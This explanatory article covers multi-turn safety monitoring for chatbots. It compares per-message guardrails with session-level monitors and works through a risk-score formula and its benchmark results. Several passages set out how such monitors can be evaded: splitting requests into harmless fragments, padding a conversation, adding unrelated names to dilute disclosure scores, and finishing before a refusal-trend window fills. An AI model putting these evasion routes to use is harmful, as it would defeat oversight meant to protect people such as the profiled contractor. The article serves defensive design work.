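# Combining conversation-level safety monitors with per-message guardrails in company assistants, tool-using agents and classroom tutors

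## What per-message moderation sees and what it misses

Companies that offer a chatbot usually put a filter between the user and the language model. The filter checks each message and each reply, and blocks those that break a content policy. Some harm builds up over a whole conversation, and a filter that judges one message at a time can let every step through. A session-level monitor runs alongside the filter and scores the conversation as a whole. Much of the difficulty is in making the two work as one system, whether the chatbot answers questions from company documents, carries out tasks through software tools or teaches schoolchildren.

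An employee asks an office assistant with access to a staff directory and a shared calendar which agency employs a contractor on his floor. Later he asks what her role on the project is, then which building she works in, and finally when she arrives and leaves on Thursdays. Colleagues ask questions like these every day, so a filter has no reason to stop any of them. But by the fourth answer, the employee knows where and when to find her. He may be arranging a handover meeting, or he may be someone she has asked the company to keep away from her. No single message distinguishes the two cases, and a filter that checks each message separately has no record that the answers together form a profile of her.

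### Terms and measures

A turn is one user message and the system's reply to it. A session is one whole conversation, so the questions about the contractor make up one session of four turns.

A turn-level guardrail is a filter that allows or blocks a single message or reply. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells one called Bedrock Guardrails. *Build safe generative AI applications like a Pro*, an AWS guide from March 2026, describes how it works. The service first checks the user's input against the operator's policies. If it blocks the input, the user gets a prepared message. Otherwise the model writes a reply, which the service also checks before the user receives it.

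Many guardrails use a guard model, a language model trained or prompted to label text as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter guard model from Meta, outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if the label is "unsafe", lists the categories that the text violates.

Most such labels are based on a score, and the system acts when the score is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, for example, a session that scores 0.7 raises an alert. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful sessions but also disturbs more harmless users. In some products, a higher setting can mean a lower threshold. Bedrock's "HIGH" filter strength, for example, blocks content even when the classifier has low confidence that it is harmful.

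Suppose a monitor scores 1,000 sessions, 20 of them harmful. It flags 16 of the harmful sessions and 49 of the 980 harmless ones.

- The detection rate is the share of harmful sessions that the monitor flags: 16 of 20, or 80%. Papers call it the true positive rate (TPR) or recall.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless sessions that it flags: 49 of 980, or 5%. Papers call it the false positive rate (FPR).
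- Precision is the share of alerts that are correct: 16 of 65, or about 25%.

Three in four alerts here are wrong, even though only one in twenty harmless sessions triggers an alert. The share of correct alerts falls further as harmful sessions get rarer. If only 2 in 1,000 sessions were harmful and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about 3% of alerts would be correct.

AUROC measures ranking without any threshold, as the chance that a random harmful session scores above a random harmless one. If two harmful sessions score 0.9 and 0.5, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the harmful session scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

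### Harm that accumulates across turns

The name for the failure in the contractor session comes from two independent researchers and a colleague at Flinders University in Australia. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, call it conversational risk accumulation, and they define it formally. A session S is a sequence of turns t₁ to tₙ, and each turn pairs a user message with a reply. A label y(S) equals 1 if the session as a whole violates the policy and 0 if it does not. A turn-level score g(tᵢ), between 0 and 1, depends on the current turn alone. A history-based score G(tᵢ) depends on the current turn and on all the turns before it. The session exhibits risk accumulation when three conditions hold together:

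1. y(S) = 1: the session is harmful.
2. The highest g(tᵢ) stays below the turn threshold τ, so every turn passes.
3. For some scoring function G, the highest G(tᵢ) reaches or exceeds the session threshold θ.

Invented scores for the contractor session show how the conditions fit together. Let τ be 0.5 and θ be 0.6.

| Turn | Question about the contractor | Turn score g | Session score G |
|---|---|---|---|
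| 1 | Which agency employs her? | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | What is her role? | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 3 | Which building does she work in? | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| 4 | When does she arrive and leave on Thursdays? | 0.15 | 0.70 |

The highest turn score is 0.15, far below 0.5, while the session score crosses 0.6 at the fourth turn. If the employee really is a danger to her, the session meets all three conditions.

Under the second condition, whether a session counts as risk accumulation depends on the filter. If an operator lowered τ to 0.1, the filter would block the third and fourth questions and the session would no longer count, but the filter would also block everyone who asks where a colleague sits.

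As written, the third condition is weak, because a function that gave every session the top score would satisfy it. The condition is only useful with a limit on false alarms. Mishra and colleagues add this limit when they test detectors, by setting the threshold on a mixture of harmful and harmless sessions and reporting how often harmless ones trigger it.

The definition also doesn't require an attacker. The abstract of an earlier version, *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (April 2026), covers both "adversarial and incidental" patterns. A well-meaning user can assemble a profile that nobody should have, and the session then violates the policy regardless of the user's intent.

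Mishra and colleagues distinguish five types, according to how the risk builds up:

- In fragmentation, a user splits a prohibited request into narrow questions that look harmless. Each answer is acceptable, but the answers together amount to the instructions that the system would have refused to give.
- In behavioural conditioning, a user keeps reframing a restricted request and pressing a little further each time. The model's replies move from refusal towards compliance without any one reply standing out.
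- In aggregation leakage, facts that are innocuous one by one combine into something sensitive, as in the contractor session.
- In intent drift, a session starts with an ordinary task and its goal shifts towards a harmful one through small topic changes, each reasonable where it occurs.
- In context poisoning, misleading material enters the conversation history, for example text that imitates a policy. Later replies then build on it, because the system treats earlier turns as trustworthy.

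Aggregation leakage has the longest research history of the types on the list, and the others have less evidence behind them. Researchers on database privacy showed long ago that records which look safe field by field can identify a person once someone links them, and they built formal protections such as k-anonymity. The paper presents its list as a starting point and has yet to establish that the types exclude one another or that human annotators would agree on how to tell them apart. The released test conversations cover fragmentation, behavioural conditioning and aggregation leakage, plus two patterns from outside the list, which are getting the model to play a character and burying a harmful turn among long distractions. Intent drift and context poisoning did not yet have their own test sessions, so the case for them rests on an argument and a few sketched examples.

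### How much history moderation tools receive

Whether existing products already cover this depends on what text they receive and what they check it for. The documentation for five widely used tools describes three arrangements.

Some tools work on the current message alone. NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for adding checks to chat applications, has a built-in input check that asks a language model whether "the user message below" complies with company policy. The example prompts in NVIDIA's *LLM Self-Check* have a slot for one user message and none for earlier ones. In NVIDIA's *Prompt Templates*, a template for a dedicated guard model likewise inserts the user's input and requests separate safety ratings for the user message and the response.

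NeMo Guardrails shortens any prompt that exceeds a set length, which is 16,000 characters by default, or roughly 2,700 English words. According to NVIDIA's *Configuration Structure*, it removes the oldest turns first. In a session that builds slowly, those are the turns that show what the user originally wanted.

Microsoft's default is similar. Its documentation for the older, "classic" version of Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, covers models that developers reach through the chat interface. It lists hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm as risks that the safety system detects "on the latest 'user' content", with an optional check for attempts to override the model's instructions. Developers can also mark off documents inside the prompt so that the system searches them for hidden commands. Foundry's newer guardrails, which use classifiers from Azure AI Content Safety,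 can check an agent at four points: the user's input, the agent's proposed call to a tool, the tool's response and the final output. Microsoft offers the two tool checks as previews. These checks cover more of a single exchange, which matters a good deal for agents, but they do not by themselves connect one exchange to the next. A developer can also call Azure AI Content Safety directly. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* describes a text service that rates the severity of the same four kinds of harm in whatever text the developer submits, so it checks earlier messages only if the developer includes them.

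Guard models often receive much more than a single message. Meta's template for Llama Guard 4 has room for a conversation of many turns. The instruction below the conversation, given in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, is to assess "ONLY THE LAST" user message or the last reply. In the first version's template, Meta requested an assessment of the user or the agent "in the above conversation", with no such limit, but it had added the limit, in capitals, by version 2.

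The first version's training did not match its broader wording. To build the training data for *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) kept only the first human message from each of a set of conversations between people and an AI assistant. They generated new replies to these messages and had an in-house team label 13,997 message–reply pairs. The model accepted long conversations as input, but each example it learned the policy from contained a single exchange.

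Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from the developers of the Qwen language models, also receives the dialogue so far as context, but its verdict covers "the user's latest query or the assistant's response" (Qwen Team, *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). A streaming variant checks a reply piece by piece while the chatbot is still writing it. Its verdict comes earlier but still covers only the current message or reply.

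Bedrock Guardrails starts from the opposite default. Unless a developer marks out particular text, the guardrail assesses all the messages in a request, as AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* explains. Once the developer marks any block of text, it assesses only the marked blocks, apart from some policies such as word filters, which may still apply to the rest. (It does not assess the results that tools return or the arguments that the model sends to them, marked or not.)

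However, AWS advises against checking the full history. Its guide gives the example of a shop whose guardrail blocks talk of bananas. A customer asks about bananas, is refused, and then asks to book a flight. If the guardrail assesses the entire history, it blocks the flight question too, because the word is still in the log, and the customer can't continue. AWS therefore recommends checking only the latest input or a few recent turns, which also saves money and time. Checking the full history at each turn of a 20-turn session means processing 210 turns in total, compared with 20 if only the latest turn is checked. AWS acknowledges in the same guide that some attacks span several turns, and suggests starting with one turn and adjusting from there.

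Guardrails in some smaller products check only the last message of a conversation. Writer, which sells tools for building AI applications, says in its documentation that this is how guardrails work in its no-code chat apps. A contributor to the web publishing system Drupal reported a fault in two guardrail plugins, which received the full chat history but checked only its final message (Drupal, *Guardrail plugins only evaluate the last message*).

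### Reading a conversation and judging it

A guard model may therefore read the whole transcript and still judge only the latest message. The history does help with that judgment, since "How would I do that at home?" is harmless after a question about bread and alarming after a question about explosives. But in the contractor session, the concern is what the questions add up to. "When does she arrive and leave on Thursdays?" is an ordinary message, even after the three earlier questions. A capable guard model might connect the four and answer "unsafe" anyway. Some do separate harmful from harmless sessions when testers give them complete transcripts, which makes them candidates for the second layer. However, the standard template does not instruct the model to judge the session as a whole, so an operator who uses it can't rely on the model to do so.

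Giving an ordinary filter more text does not solve the problem either. The banana guardrail searched the full history for forbidden content. That approach blocks the customer who wants a flight, yet still passes the contractor session because none of its four turns contains anything forbidden. To catch a problem that builds up across turns, a component has to assess their combined effect.

A guard model keeps nothing between calls, so each label depends only on the text the application sends with that call. A session-level monitor instead updates a compact record after each turn. In the design by Mishra and colleagues, the record covers how far the conversation has moved from its stated purpose, which facts the system has disclosed about each person or organisation, and whether refusals are becoming rarer. For a person, the listed facts are name, employer, role, location, schedule and contact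 details, so the fourth answer about the contractor nearly completes her entry. Booking systems have long kept similar records of a customer's destination and travel dates.

New interfaces make a conversation-level monitor easier to build, but they don't provide one. AWS's *Concepts* documents a detection service, InvokeGuardrailChecks, that takes a conversation of several turns and returns scores for harmful content, personal data and attempts to manipulate the model. The service never blocks anything. The developer's own software has to store the scores, combine them over a session and choose a response.

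### Why both layers are necessary

A turn-level guardrail is meant to stop a message or reply that is unacceptable by itself, and it usually gives a yes or no. A session-level monitor measures a pattern, and Mishra and colleagues have it produce scores, mild notices to the user and, optionally, audit logs. When a score crosses the threshold, they suggest a warning, some added friction, a log entry or a switch to stricter rules. Milder responses suit the uncertainty because the employee asking about the contractor may well be arranging that handover, and a refusal based on four innocent questions would be hard to explain to him.

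The monitor cannot replace the guardrail, because a user can ask for something openly harmful in the first message, when there is no history to score. The reference procedure of Mishra and colleagues scores each turn's message and reply together, so it produces a result only after the model has answered. Two of its three signals would also fail on a conversation that opens with a harmful request and keeps to it. Such a conversation shows no drift because it never moves away from its starting point. Mishra and colleagues expect the signal for weakening refusals to register only after a full window of turns, six by default, from the start of the decline. A guardrail on the input can block the same request before the model replies.

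For these reasons, the monitor is meant to run alongside existing filters. The learned version of its scorer also takes the turn-level filter's score as an input at every turn, so removing the filter would weaken the monitor too.

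## Computing a risk score for a whole conversation

After each turn, the monitor that Mishra and colleagues propose turns its record of the session into three signals, for drift (S₁), disclosures (S₂) and weakening refusals (S₃), and combines them into one number between 0 and 1. The loop has six steps:

1. When the session opens, store an encoding of what the user wants, an empty record of disclosed facts and an empty list of refusals.
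2. After each turn, encode a summary of the conversation and compare it with the opening. The difference is S₁.
3. Extract names and facts from the reply, add them to the record and compute S₂.
4. Note whether the reply was a refusal, and compute S₃ from the trend over recent replies.
5. Bring S₁ and S₃ onto a scale from 0 to 1, then add the three signals with fixed weights.
6. If the total reaches the session threshold, warn the user or intervene in some other way.

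An operator can check any alert from this loop with a calculator, which is much of its appeal. Working through the arithmetic also reveals several faults, some of which would stop the monitor from warning anyone about the contractor.

### Drift from the opening request

S₁ depends on a sentence encoder, a small model that turns a text into a list of numbers (an embedding). Texts with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. With e₀ for the opening intent and eₜ for the summary at turn t, the signal is

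S₁(t) = 1 − cos(e₀, eₜ).

S₁ runs from 0 to 2. If the summary at turn five has a cosine similarity of 0.4 with the opening, S₁ is 0.6. Unrelated passages usually have a cosine similarity near 0, so few sessions score much above 1.

Users of office assistants seldom state their intent, so the monitor has to infer it from something else. In the developer guide *Conversational Risk Accumulation*, Mishra (2026) suggests using the session's first message and recommends storing it under the session's own identifier. If the software instead keeps a single value in the browser for all sessions, the monitor can compare a new chat with the first message of an old one, making the new chat appear to have drifted from the start.

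The reference implementation encodes the summary with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small public encoder that cuts off any text beyond its input limit. In *Model Card describes input size as 256 but Tokenizer is using 512*, luciancap001, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, points out that the encoder's documentation gives this limit as 256 word pieces (words or fragments of words), while its files now allow 512. If a long summary describes the conversation in order, the encoder drops the latest events, which S₁ should compare with the opening. Developers should therefore set the limit explicitly and keep summaries short.

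Even a well-built S₁ measures only a change of topic, which is often harmless. Someone planning a trip moves from flights to restaurants, while the questions about the contractor all concern one person. Mishra and colleagues therefore treat drift as a weak indicator that adds to the total but should not trigger an intervention on its own.

### Facts disclosed about each person

For S₂, the monitor keeps what Mishra and colleagues call an information accumulation graph. Each person, organisation or place that appears in a reply gets an entry with a fixed list of attributes. The graph also links entries that have a disclosed relationship, but the links do not enter the formula. For each entry k, the monitor works out three quantities:

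- the coverage aₖ, which is the share of the listed attributes that the system has disclosed;
- the weight wₖ, which is the sum of the sensitivity weights of those attributes;
- the maximum weight, which is what wₖ would be if the system had disclosed everything on the list.

The signal is then

S₂(t) = Σ wₖ · f(aₖ) / Σ wₖᵐᵃˣ, with f(a) = a².

Squaring the coverage makes a nearly complete profile count for much more than a few scattered facts. The reference weight for an attribute is 0.05 if it is public, 0.10 if internal, 0.20 if confidential and 0.35 if restricted.

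Suppose the operator rates a person's name and employer as public, role as internal, location and schedule as confidential, and contact details as restricted. The maximum weight is 0.95. Suppose also that the assistant's first answer gives the contractor's name and agency, and that the employee adds a fifth question asking for her phone number.

| Turn | New facts in the reply | Attributes disclosed | Weight w | Coverage squared | S₂ |
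|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Name, employer | 2 of 6 | 0.10 | 0.111 | 0.012 |
| 2 | Role | 3 of 6 | 0.20 | 0.250 | 0.053 |
| 3 | Location | 4 of 6 | 0.40 | 0.444 | 0.187 |
| 4 | Schedule | 5 of 6 | 0.60 | 0.694 | 0.439 |
| 5 | Contact details | 6 of 6 | 0.95 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The reference warning level for S₂ is 0.20, so the monitor warns at the fourth turn, when the employee learns her hours.

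That warning depends on facts that hardly matter to her safety. If the employee already knows her agency and role, he needs to ask only for her building and hours. The record then holds her name, location and schedule, and S₂ is 0.118, too low for a warning. A name and a private phone number together score 0.047. The formula gives more complete profiles higher scores, but a quite incomplete profile can still be dangerous. An operator can shorten the attribute list to the facts that matter most, or use f(a) = a in place of a². With the second change, the name, location and schedule score 0.237, and the monitor issues a warning. It also warns one turn earlier in the longer session, and more often about people who ask ordinary staff directory questions.

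The weights are a matter of judgement. Mishra and colleagues say their four tiers mirror a scheme from NIST, the US standards agency. But NIST's *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Systems to Security Categories* (2024), a working draft of a revision to the guidance they cite, has three impact levels (low, moderate and high). The draft does support the idea behind S₂, because it defines personal data to include information that identifies someone "either alone or when combined with other information".

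Mishra and colleagues recommend testing the weights at up to 50% above and below the reference values. The test is informative only if the operator varies the weights separately, because S₂ is a ratio and scaling them all together doesn't change it. For instance, halving the weight for contact details raises S₂ at the third turn from 0.187 to 0.229 and triggers the warning one turn earlier.

Filling in the record is harder than adding up the score. The reference implementation finds people, organisations and places with a small English model from spaCy, an open-source library for processing text, and uses fixed patterns for strings such as email addresses and account numbers. A name recogniser can pick out the contractor's name, but it does not identify "8:30" as her arrival time. To get the scores in the table, an operator has to add software that links each fact to a person and an attribute.

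The software must also recognise the same person under different names. The reference rules convert names to lower case, apply simple aliases and then require an exact match. If the first two replies use the contractor's full name and the next two use her initials, the monitor may open two entries for her. Each entry then holds three attributes, and S₂ after the fourth turn is 0.086 instead of 0.439.

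S₂ can also be too high for harmless conversations about public figures. In the harmless test sessions that Mishra and colleagues generated, users ask about people such as Marie Curie, and the replies contain many names and places. With the reference extractor, these sessions can score higher than sessions that assemble a profile of a private person.

### Weakening refusals

To compute S₃, the monitor marks each reply as 1 if it refuses or hedges and 0 if it complies. It then fits a straight line to the marks in a window of recent replies, six by default. S₃ is the slope of that line with its sign reversed, so a positive value means refusals are becoming rarer. For example, three refusals followed by three compliant replies give a slope of −0.26 and an S₃ of 0.26.

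Implementers first need to decide whether 1 marks compliance or refusal, because Mishra and colleagues use both definitions. They introduce the variable as 1 for a compliant reply, then call it a refusal indicator when they compute the slope. If 1 marks compliance, the six replies above give −0.26, so a model that is gradually giving in appears to be getting safer. A quick way to catch this error is to run those six replies through the code and check that the result is positive.

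The marks come from a list of refusal and hedging phrases. Mishra and colleagues compared this keyword method with labels from Llama Guard 3 on 200 excerpts. The two agreed on 11.5% of them, and agreement was zero after correcting for chance. Llama Guard labels whether text is safe, not whether a reply refuses, so this result does not prove that the keyword list misses refusals. However, there is still no evidence that S₃ measures refusals. Mishra and colleagues recommend calibrating the signal against a trained refusal classifier on the deployment's own traffic.

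The window also delays detection. If S₃ needs all six turns to register a decline, as Mishra and colleagues expect, an attack that succeeds within five is over before the signal can help. The slope can move sooner, since five refusals followed by one compliant reply already give an S₃ of 0.14. But one compliant reply may mean only that the user asked something harmless, and software that reacts to it will raise many false alarms. Mishra and colleagues consider windows of 4 to 10 turns practical, with shorter windows reacting faster but being more prone to noise.

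The signal also fades. Once the model has complied six times in a row, every mark in the window is 0, the slope is flat and S₃ is the same as in a session where the model never had reason to refuse. In the April version of their paper, Mishra and colleagues argued that S₃ would not recover by itself during an attack, but it does once the attack has fully succeeded. The monitor should therefore keep the highest score so far in the session, or clear an alert only after a sustained period of low risk.

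A running total avoids the fixed window. *SafeDream* (2026) describes a detector for attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. The detector uses the cumulative sum, a method from industrial quality control. It converts each turn's risk score r to log-odds, ln(r / (1 − r)), subtracts the average log-odds of harmless conversations and adds the result to a total that cannot fall below zero. It raises an alarm when the total reaches a set level.

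The invented turn scores for the contractor session were 0.05, 0.04, 0.10 and 0.15. If harmless conversations average −3 in log-odds (a risk of about 0.05), the cumulative sum after each turn is 0.06, 0, 0.80 and 2.07. A turn-level guardrail would pass all four scores, but an operator could set a threshold at which their cumulative sum raises an alarm. In theory, the cumulative sum has the shortest possible delay for a given false-alarm rate. The proof assumes independent observations with known distributions. Conversation turns are not independent and their distributions are not known, so the result is better taken as a reason to try the method than as a guarantee.

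### Adding the signals together

The three signals have different ranges, so the monitor rescales two of them before adding. It halves S₁ and limits the result to between 0 and 1. It passes S₃ through an S-shaped function, σ(κS₃) = 1 / (1 + e^(−κS₃)), where κ sets how sharply the function responds. The total is

CRA(t) = 0.35 · S₁/2 + 0.45 · S₂ + 0.20 · σ(κS₃),

and the reference warning level is 0.45.

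In the contractor session with a raw S₁ of 0.6 and no change in refusals, drift contributes 0.105 to the total and the refusal term contributes 0.10. At the fourth turn S₂ adds 0.197, which brings the total to 0.40, below the warning level. The total reaches 0.66 at the fifth turn and triggers a warning, but by then the phone number is already on the employee's screen. S₂ alone triggers a warning one turn earlier. An operator who monitors only the total would miss the four-turn session, so S₂ needs its own alarm.

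The refusal term adds 0.10 to that total even though the refusals have not changed, because σ(0) is 0.5. Yet in the simulation by Mishra and colleagues, harmless sessions have a mean total of 0.076 and a maximum of 0.090, values that the formula cannot produce while refusals are flat. The discrepancy arises because Mishra and colleagues added the raw signals without rescaling them in the April version, then changed the formula in the later version but kept the same weights, warning levels and simulated averages.

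The separate S₃ warning level of 0.35 no longer works for either form of the signal. Over six replies marked 0 or 1, the steepest possible decline in refusals gives a raw S₃ of 0.26, so the warning could never trigger once the window is full. The rescaled signal is 0.5 when the refusal rate is steady, so the warning would trigger in every ordinary session. One fix is to use 2σ(κS₃) − 1 and count negative values as zero, so that a steady refusal rate adds nothing. The operator then has to reset all the levels.

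The operator also has to choose κ, for which Mishra and colleagues give no value. The steepest possible decline in refusals raises the total by a negligible 0.013 with κ = 1 and by 0.086 with κ = 10.

The default weights make the total depend heavily on disclosures. Suppose a user wears down the model's refusals on a subject that involves no people or organisations, so S₂ stays at 0. Even if the refusal term reaches its maximum of 0.20, the total stays below 0.45 unless raw S₁ exceeds 1.43, which is far more than a change of topic alone produces. In the simulated session with weakening refusals, the total peaked at 0.173. Mishra and colleagues do advise changing the weights to suit the deployment, with more weight on S₃ for a customer-facing chatbot and more on S₁ for a tutor.

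### How extra names hide a profile

After the fourth turn, the employee asks who else is on the contractor's project, and the assistant lists nine names. Each new person adds 0.95 to the denominator of S₂, because all six attributes count towards the maximum, but a name alone adds only about 0.0014 to the numerator. S₂ therefore drops from 0.439 to about 0.045, even though the employee has only gained information.

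Two extra names would already bring S₂ down to 0.147, below its warning level. If the employee then gets the phone number after the list of nine, the contractor's profile is complete, but S₂ is only 0.10 and the total 0.25, so neither triggers a warning. The employee could cause this without knowing about the monitor, since people routinely ask who is on a project.

The example also contradicts Mishra and colleagues' claim that S₂ cannot fall as long as the record only grows and every turn discloses something new. The list of names meets both conditions. The proof sketch in the April version treats the denominator as fixed, which would be true only if the monitor had the full list of people before the session began.

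A simple fix is to score each person separately and take the highest result, max over k of wₖ · f(aₖ) / wₖᵐᵃˣ. The contractor's score then stays at 0.439 however many colleagues appear, and the session score cannot fall as the record grows. But the maximum does not reflect how many people are exposed. If a reply gives the locations and schedules of all ten people on the team, each of them scores 0.118 and so does the session. Mishra and colleagues name spreading disclosures over several people as a way to evade S₂. A separate count of the people about whom the system has disclosed something confidential would cover this case.

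Averaging over turns causes a similar problem. Corll (2026) proves in *Peak + Accumulation* that if every turn has the same risk score, a weighted average equals that score however many turns there are. Twenty suspicious messages at 0.5 average 0.5, so an alarm set at 0.7 never sounds. Corll proposes starting from the highest turn score and adding 0.45 times the share of turns that look suspicious, plus further amounts for variety, escalation and repeated requests. A conversation with four turns at 0.5 then scores 0.95.

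Users can still lower part of that score by padding the conversation, because the share of suspicious turns is divided by the total number of turns, which they can increase. If twelve harmless turns follow the four suspicious ones, the share drops to a quarter and the score to 0.61, below the alarm threshold. Padding does not change the highest turn score, for the same reason that it does not change the maximum over people.

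But the formula does not help with the contractor. Corll takes the turn scores from patterns that match suspicious phrases, such as a request to switch to "developer mode". The employee's questions contain no such phrase, so each scores zero and the formula has nothing to accumulate.

### A learned scorer

The weighted sum is only a little better than guessing at ranking harmful sessions above harmless ones in the test set that Mishra and colleagues generated. They keep it to explain alerts and use a learned scorer, CRA-Net, for detection. Unlike a fixed sum, a trained model can give a small rise in drift more weight when disclosures are rising too.

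CRA-Net is a recurrent neural network, which carries a set of numbers (its hidden state) from turn to turn and updates them with each new input. At every turn, it receives eight features: the three signals, the length of the reply, the turn number, the count of newly disclosed entities, the probability that the reply is a refusal, and the turn-level guardrail's own score. It then uses the hidden state to calculate the probability that the session is harmful. This requires only past and current turns, so the monitor has a score during the conversation.

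The published description leaves the size of the network uncertain. Mishra and colleagues specify two layers with a hidden state of 128 numbers and give a total of about 52,000 parameters, but two such layers would need about 152,000 and a single one about 53,000. For anyone rebuilding the network, the released code is a better guide to the design.

The training procedure labels every turn of a harmful session "harmful", including opening turns in which nothing has gone wrong yet. To limit the effect of these early labels, it weights each turn by its position, so in an eight-turn session an error on the first turn counts one eighth as much as an error on the last. Training still rewards the network for raising the score early, which helps it give prompt warnings but can cause alarms on ordinary openings.

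A network trained in this way easily learns shortcuts. If the harmful sessions in the training data are longer than the harmless ones, it can do well by counting turns. To discourage this, Mishra and colleagues put sessions of similar lengths in each training batch and also train the network adversarially. They attach a second, smaller network that predicts the turn number from CRA-Net's hidden state. Training adjusts the smaller network to improve this prediction and CRA-Net to worsen it, so CRA-Net's hidden state comes to hold less information about length. The penalty has 0.05 times the weight of the main task, and it conflicts with the use of the turn number as one of CRA-Net's eight inputs.

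Another shortcut involves the threat family, meaning the type of risk accumulation, such as fragmentation or aggregation leakage. Each family's sessions come from a limited set of templates, so the network can learn their quirks. CRA-Net DA, the variant that Mishra and colleagues recommend, adds another network that predicts the family from the hidden state at the end of the session, again with the adjustment reversed. This is meant to make the hidden state indicate whether a session is harmful but not which family it belongs to.

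The strength of that penalty depends on the data. Mishra and colleagues use 0.3 with three families and 0.1 with five, because 0.3 over-corrected on the larger set. When adversarial training is unstable, they recommend using Deep CORAL instead, which makes the hidden states of different families vary in similar ways. Neither method makes the network reliable on a family it was not trained on.

Faults in CRA-Net's inputs also affect its score. The nine extra names lower the S₂ it receives. The count of new entities jumps at the same turn, so the network could in principle learn to discount the drop, but only if the training data include sessions in which a list of names follows a profile. A reversed refusal mark or a truncated summary likewise distorts both training and use. Because the turn-level guardrail's score is an input, an operator who replaces the guardrail or changes its settings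 should check CRA-Net again and may have to retrain it.

Other learned monitors work from the content of the messages. *DeepContext* (2026) also describes a recurrent network, but its input at each turn is an embedding from an encoder tuned for the task, so the meaning of the message can affect the score directly. CRA-Net receives only eight numbers, so an operator can trace an alert to named signals and store the inputs without storing the text, but the network cannot react to a harmful pattern that leaves all eight numbers unchanged.

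## Choosing a conversation-level detector

CRA-Net reduces each turn to eight numbers before it scores a session. Other detectors process the conversation itself, check it against written rules or learn when to intervene. They differ in their inputs, outputs and what an operator has to supply.

| Detector | What it reads | What it returns | What the operator supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of signals | Drift, disclosures and refusals | A score at every turn | Weights, a list of attributes and a threshold |
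| Small trained sequence model, such as CRA-Net | Eight numbers per turn | A score at every turn | Labelled sessions for each type of harm |
| Guard model over the full transcript | All the text so far | A label or a score | Computing power for a second model |
| General language model as judge | All the text so far and a written policy | A verdict or a score | A prompt, plus an outside service or a model of its own |
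| Written rules over event sequences | Facts that software extracts from each turn | An alarm that names the rule and the turns | Rules, and software that finds the facts |
| Monitor trained to intervene | All the text so far, in some designs with the draft reply | A decision to pass, warn, steer or block | Training conversations that show when to act |

### Results on CRA-Bench

To compare detectors, Mishra and colleagues generated CRA-Bench, a set of 1,200 eight-turn sessions built from templates. Half are harmful, and the other half are harmless counterparts on similar topics. Every session has the same length, so a detector can't identify the harmful ones by counting turns. The sessions are split equally among fragmentation, behavioural conditioning and aggregation leakage. The researchers trained the learned detectors on 720 sessions and used another 240 to set each detector's threshold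 at the level where it caught 90% of the harmful sessions in that group. They used the remaining 240 for testing.

Mishra and colleagues tested whether the networks had only learned the wording of the templates. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write eight paraphrases of each of the 75 templates, then generated a second set of 1,200 sessions from the larger pool of templates and repeated the whole procedure.

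| Detector | AUROC, original | AUROC, paraphrased | False alarms, original | False alarms, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.598 | 0.569 | 66.7% | 72.5% |
| CRA-Net | 0.993 | 0.829 | 0.8% | 42.5% |
| CRA-Net without the length penalty | 0.881 | 0.931 | 45.0% | 24.2% |
| CRA-Net DA (family-adversarial) | 0.919 | 0.919 | 29.2% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0% | 0% |

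The weighted sum flags two-thirds of the harmless twins. Its overall AUROC of 0.598 combines very different results: 0.985 for fragmentation, 1.000 for conditioning and 0.159 for aggregation leakage, where famous names raise the harmless twins' scores. The two high results may not hold for real attacks. Drift alone does as well on both types, probably because the harmful templates move further from their opening than the harmless ones do, and real attackers have no reason to follow that pattern.

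CRA-Net looks almost perfect on the original sessions but much weaker on the paraphrased ones, where its AUROC for fragmentation is 0.417, worse than guessing. Mishra and colleagues recommend the family-adversarial version mainly because its overall AUROC is the same on both sets. That match is partly luck, since paraphrasing did change the model's behaviour, raising its AUROC for fragmentation from 0.534 to 0.735.

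CRA-Net also doesn't have the highest AUROC among the trained networks. The version without the length penalty reaches 0.931 on the paraphrased set. That version's false-alarm rate is higher, but the test is too small to compare the rates reliably, since the 95% confidence interval for that rate is 0.8% to 61%. The penalty raised CRA-Net's AUROC on the original sessions and lowered it on the paraphrased ones, so these results don't show whether it helps in general.

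Even the paraphrased test is fairly easy. The training and test sessions draw on the same set of paraphrases, so the same sentence can appear in both. The results show how well a detector handles varied wording, but not whether it can handle wording it has never seen.

Mishra and colleagues later expanded the paraphrased set to 2,000 sessions by adding the two families that were not on their list, playing a character and burying a request. A detector that relies on drift fails on both. The weighted sum scored 0.268 and 0.255 on them, while CRA-Net, trained on all five families, scored between 0.864 and 0.998 on each.

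### Types of harm missing from the training data

An operator rarely has examples of every way users might misuse a chatbot. Mishra and colleagues therefore left one family of misuse at a time out of the training data and tested the network on that family alone.

On the original three families, CRA-Net still ranked conditioning sessions perfectly after training only on the other two. For fragmentation its AUROC was 0.447. For aggregation leakage it was 0.000, which means that every harmful session scored below every harmless one. Training on four families and testing on the fifth gave better but uneven results:

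| Family left out of training | CRA-Net | CRA-Net DA | CRA-Net with Deep CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation | 0.339 | 0.259 | 0.462 |
| Behavioural conditioning | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.927 |
| Aggregation leakage | 0.418 | 0.511 | 0.340 |
| Playing a character | 0.745 | 0.705 | 0.984 |
| Burying a request | 0.636 | 0.762 | 0.461 |
| Mean | 0.628 | 0.647 | 0.635 |

On the paraphrased sessions, CRA-Net's mean rose from 0.384 with two training families to 0.628 with four. Part of that rise comes from the two new families, which were easier. Over the three families in both tests, the mean rose to 0.586.

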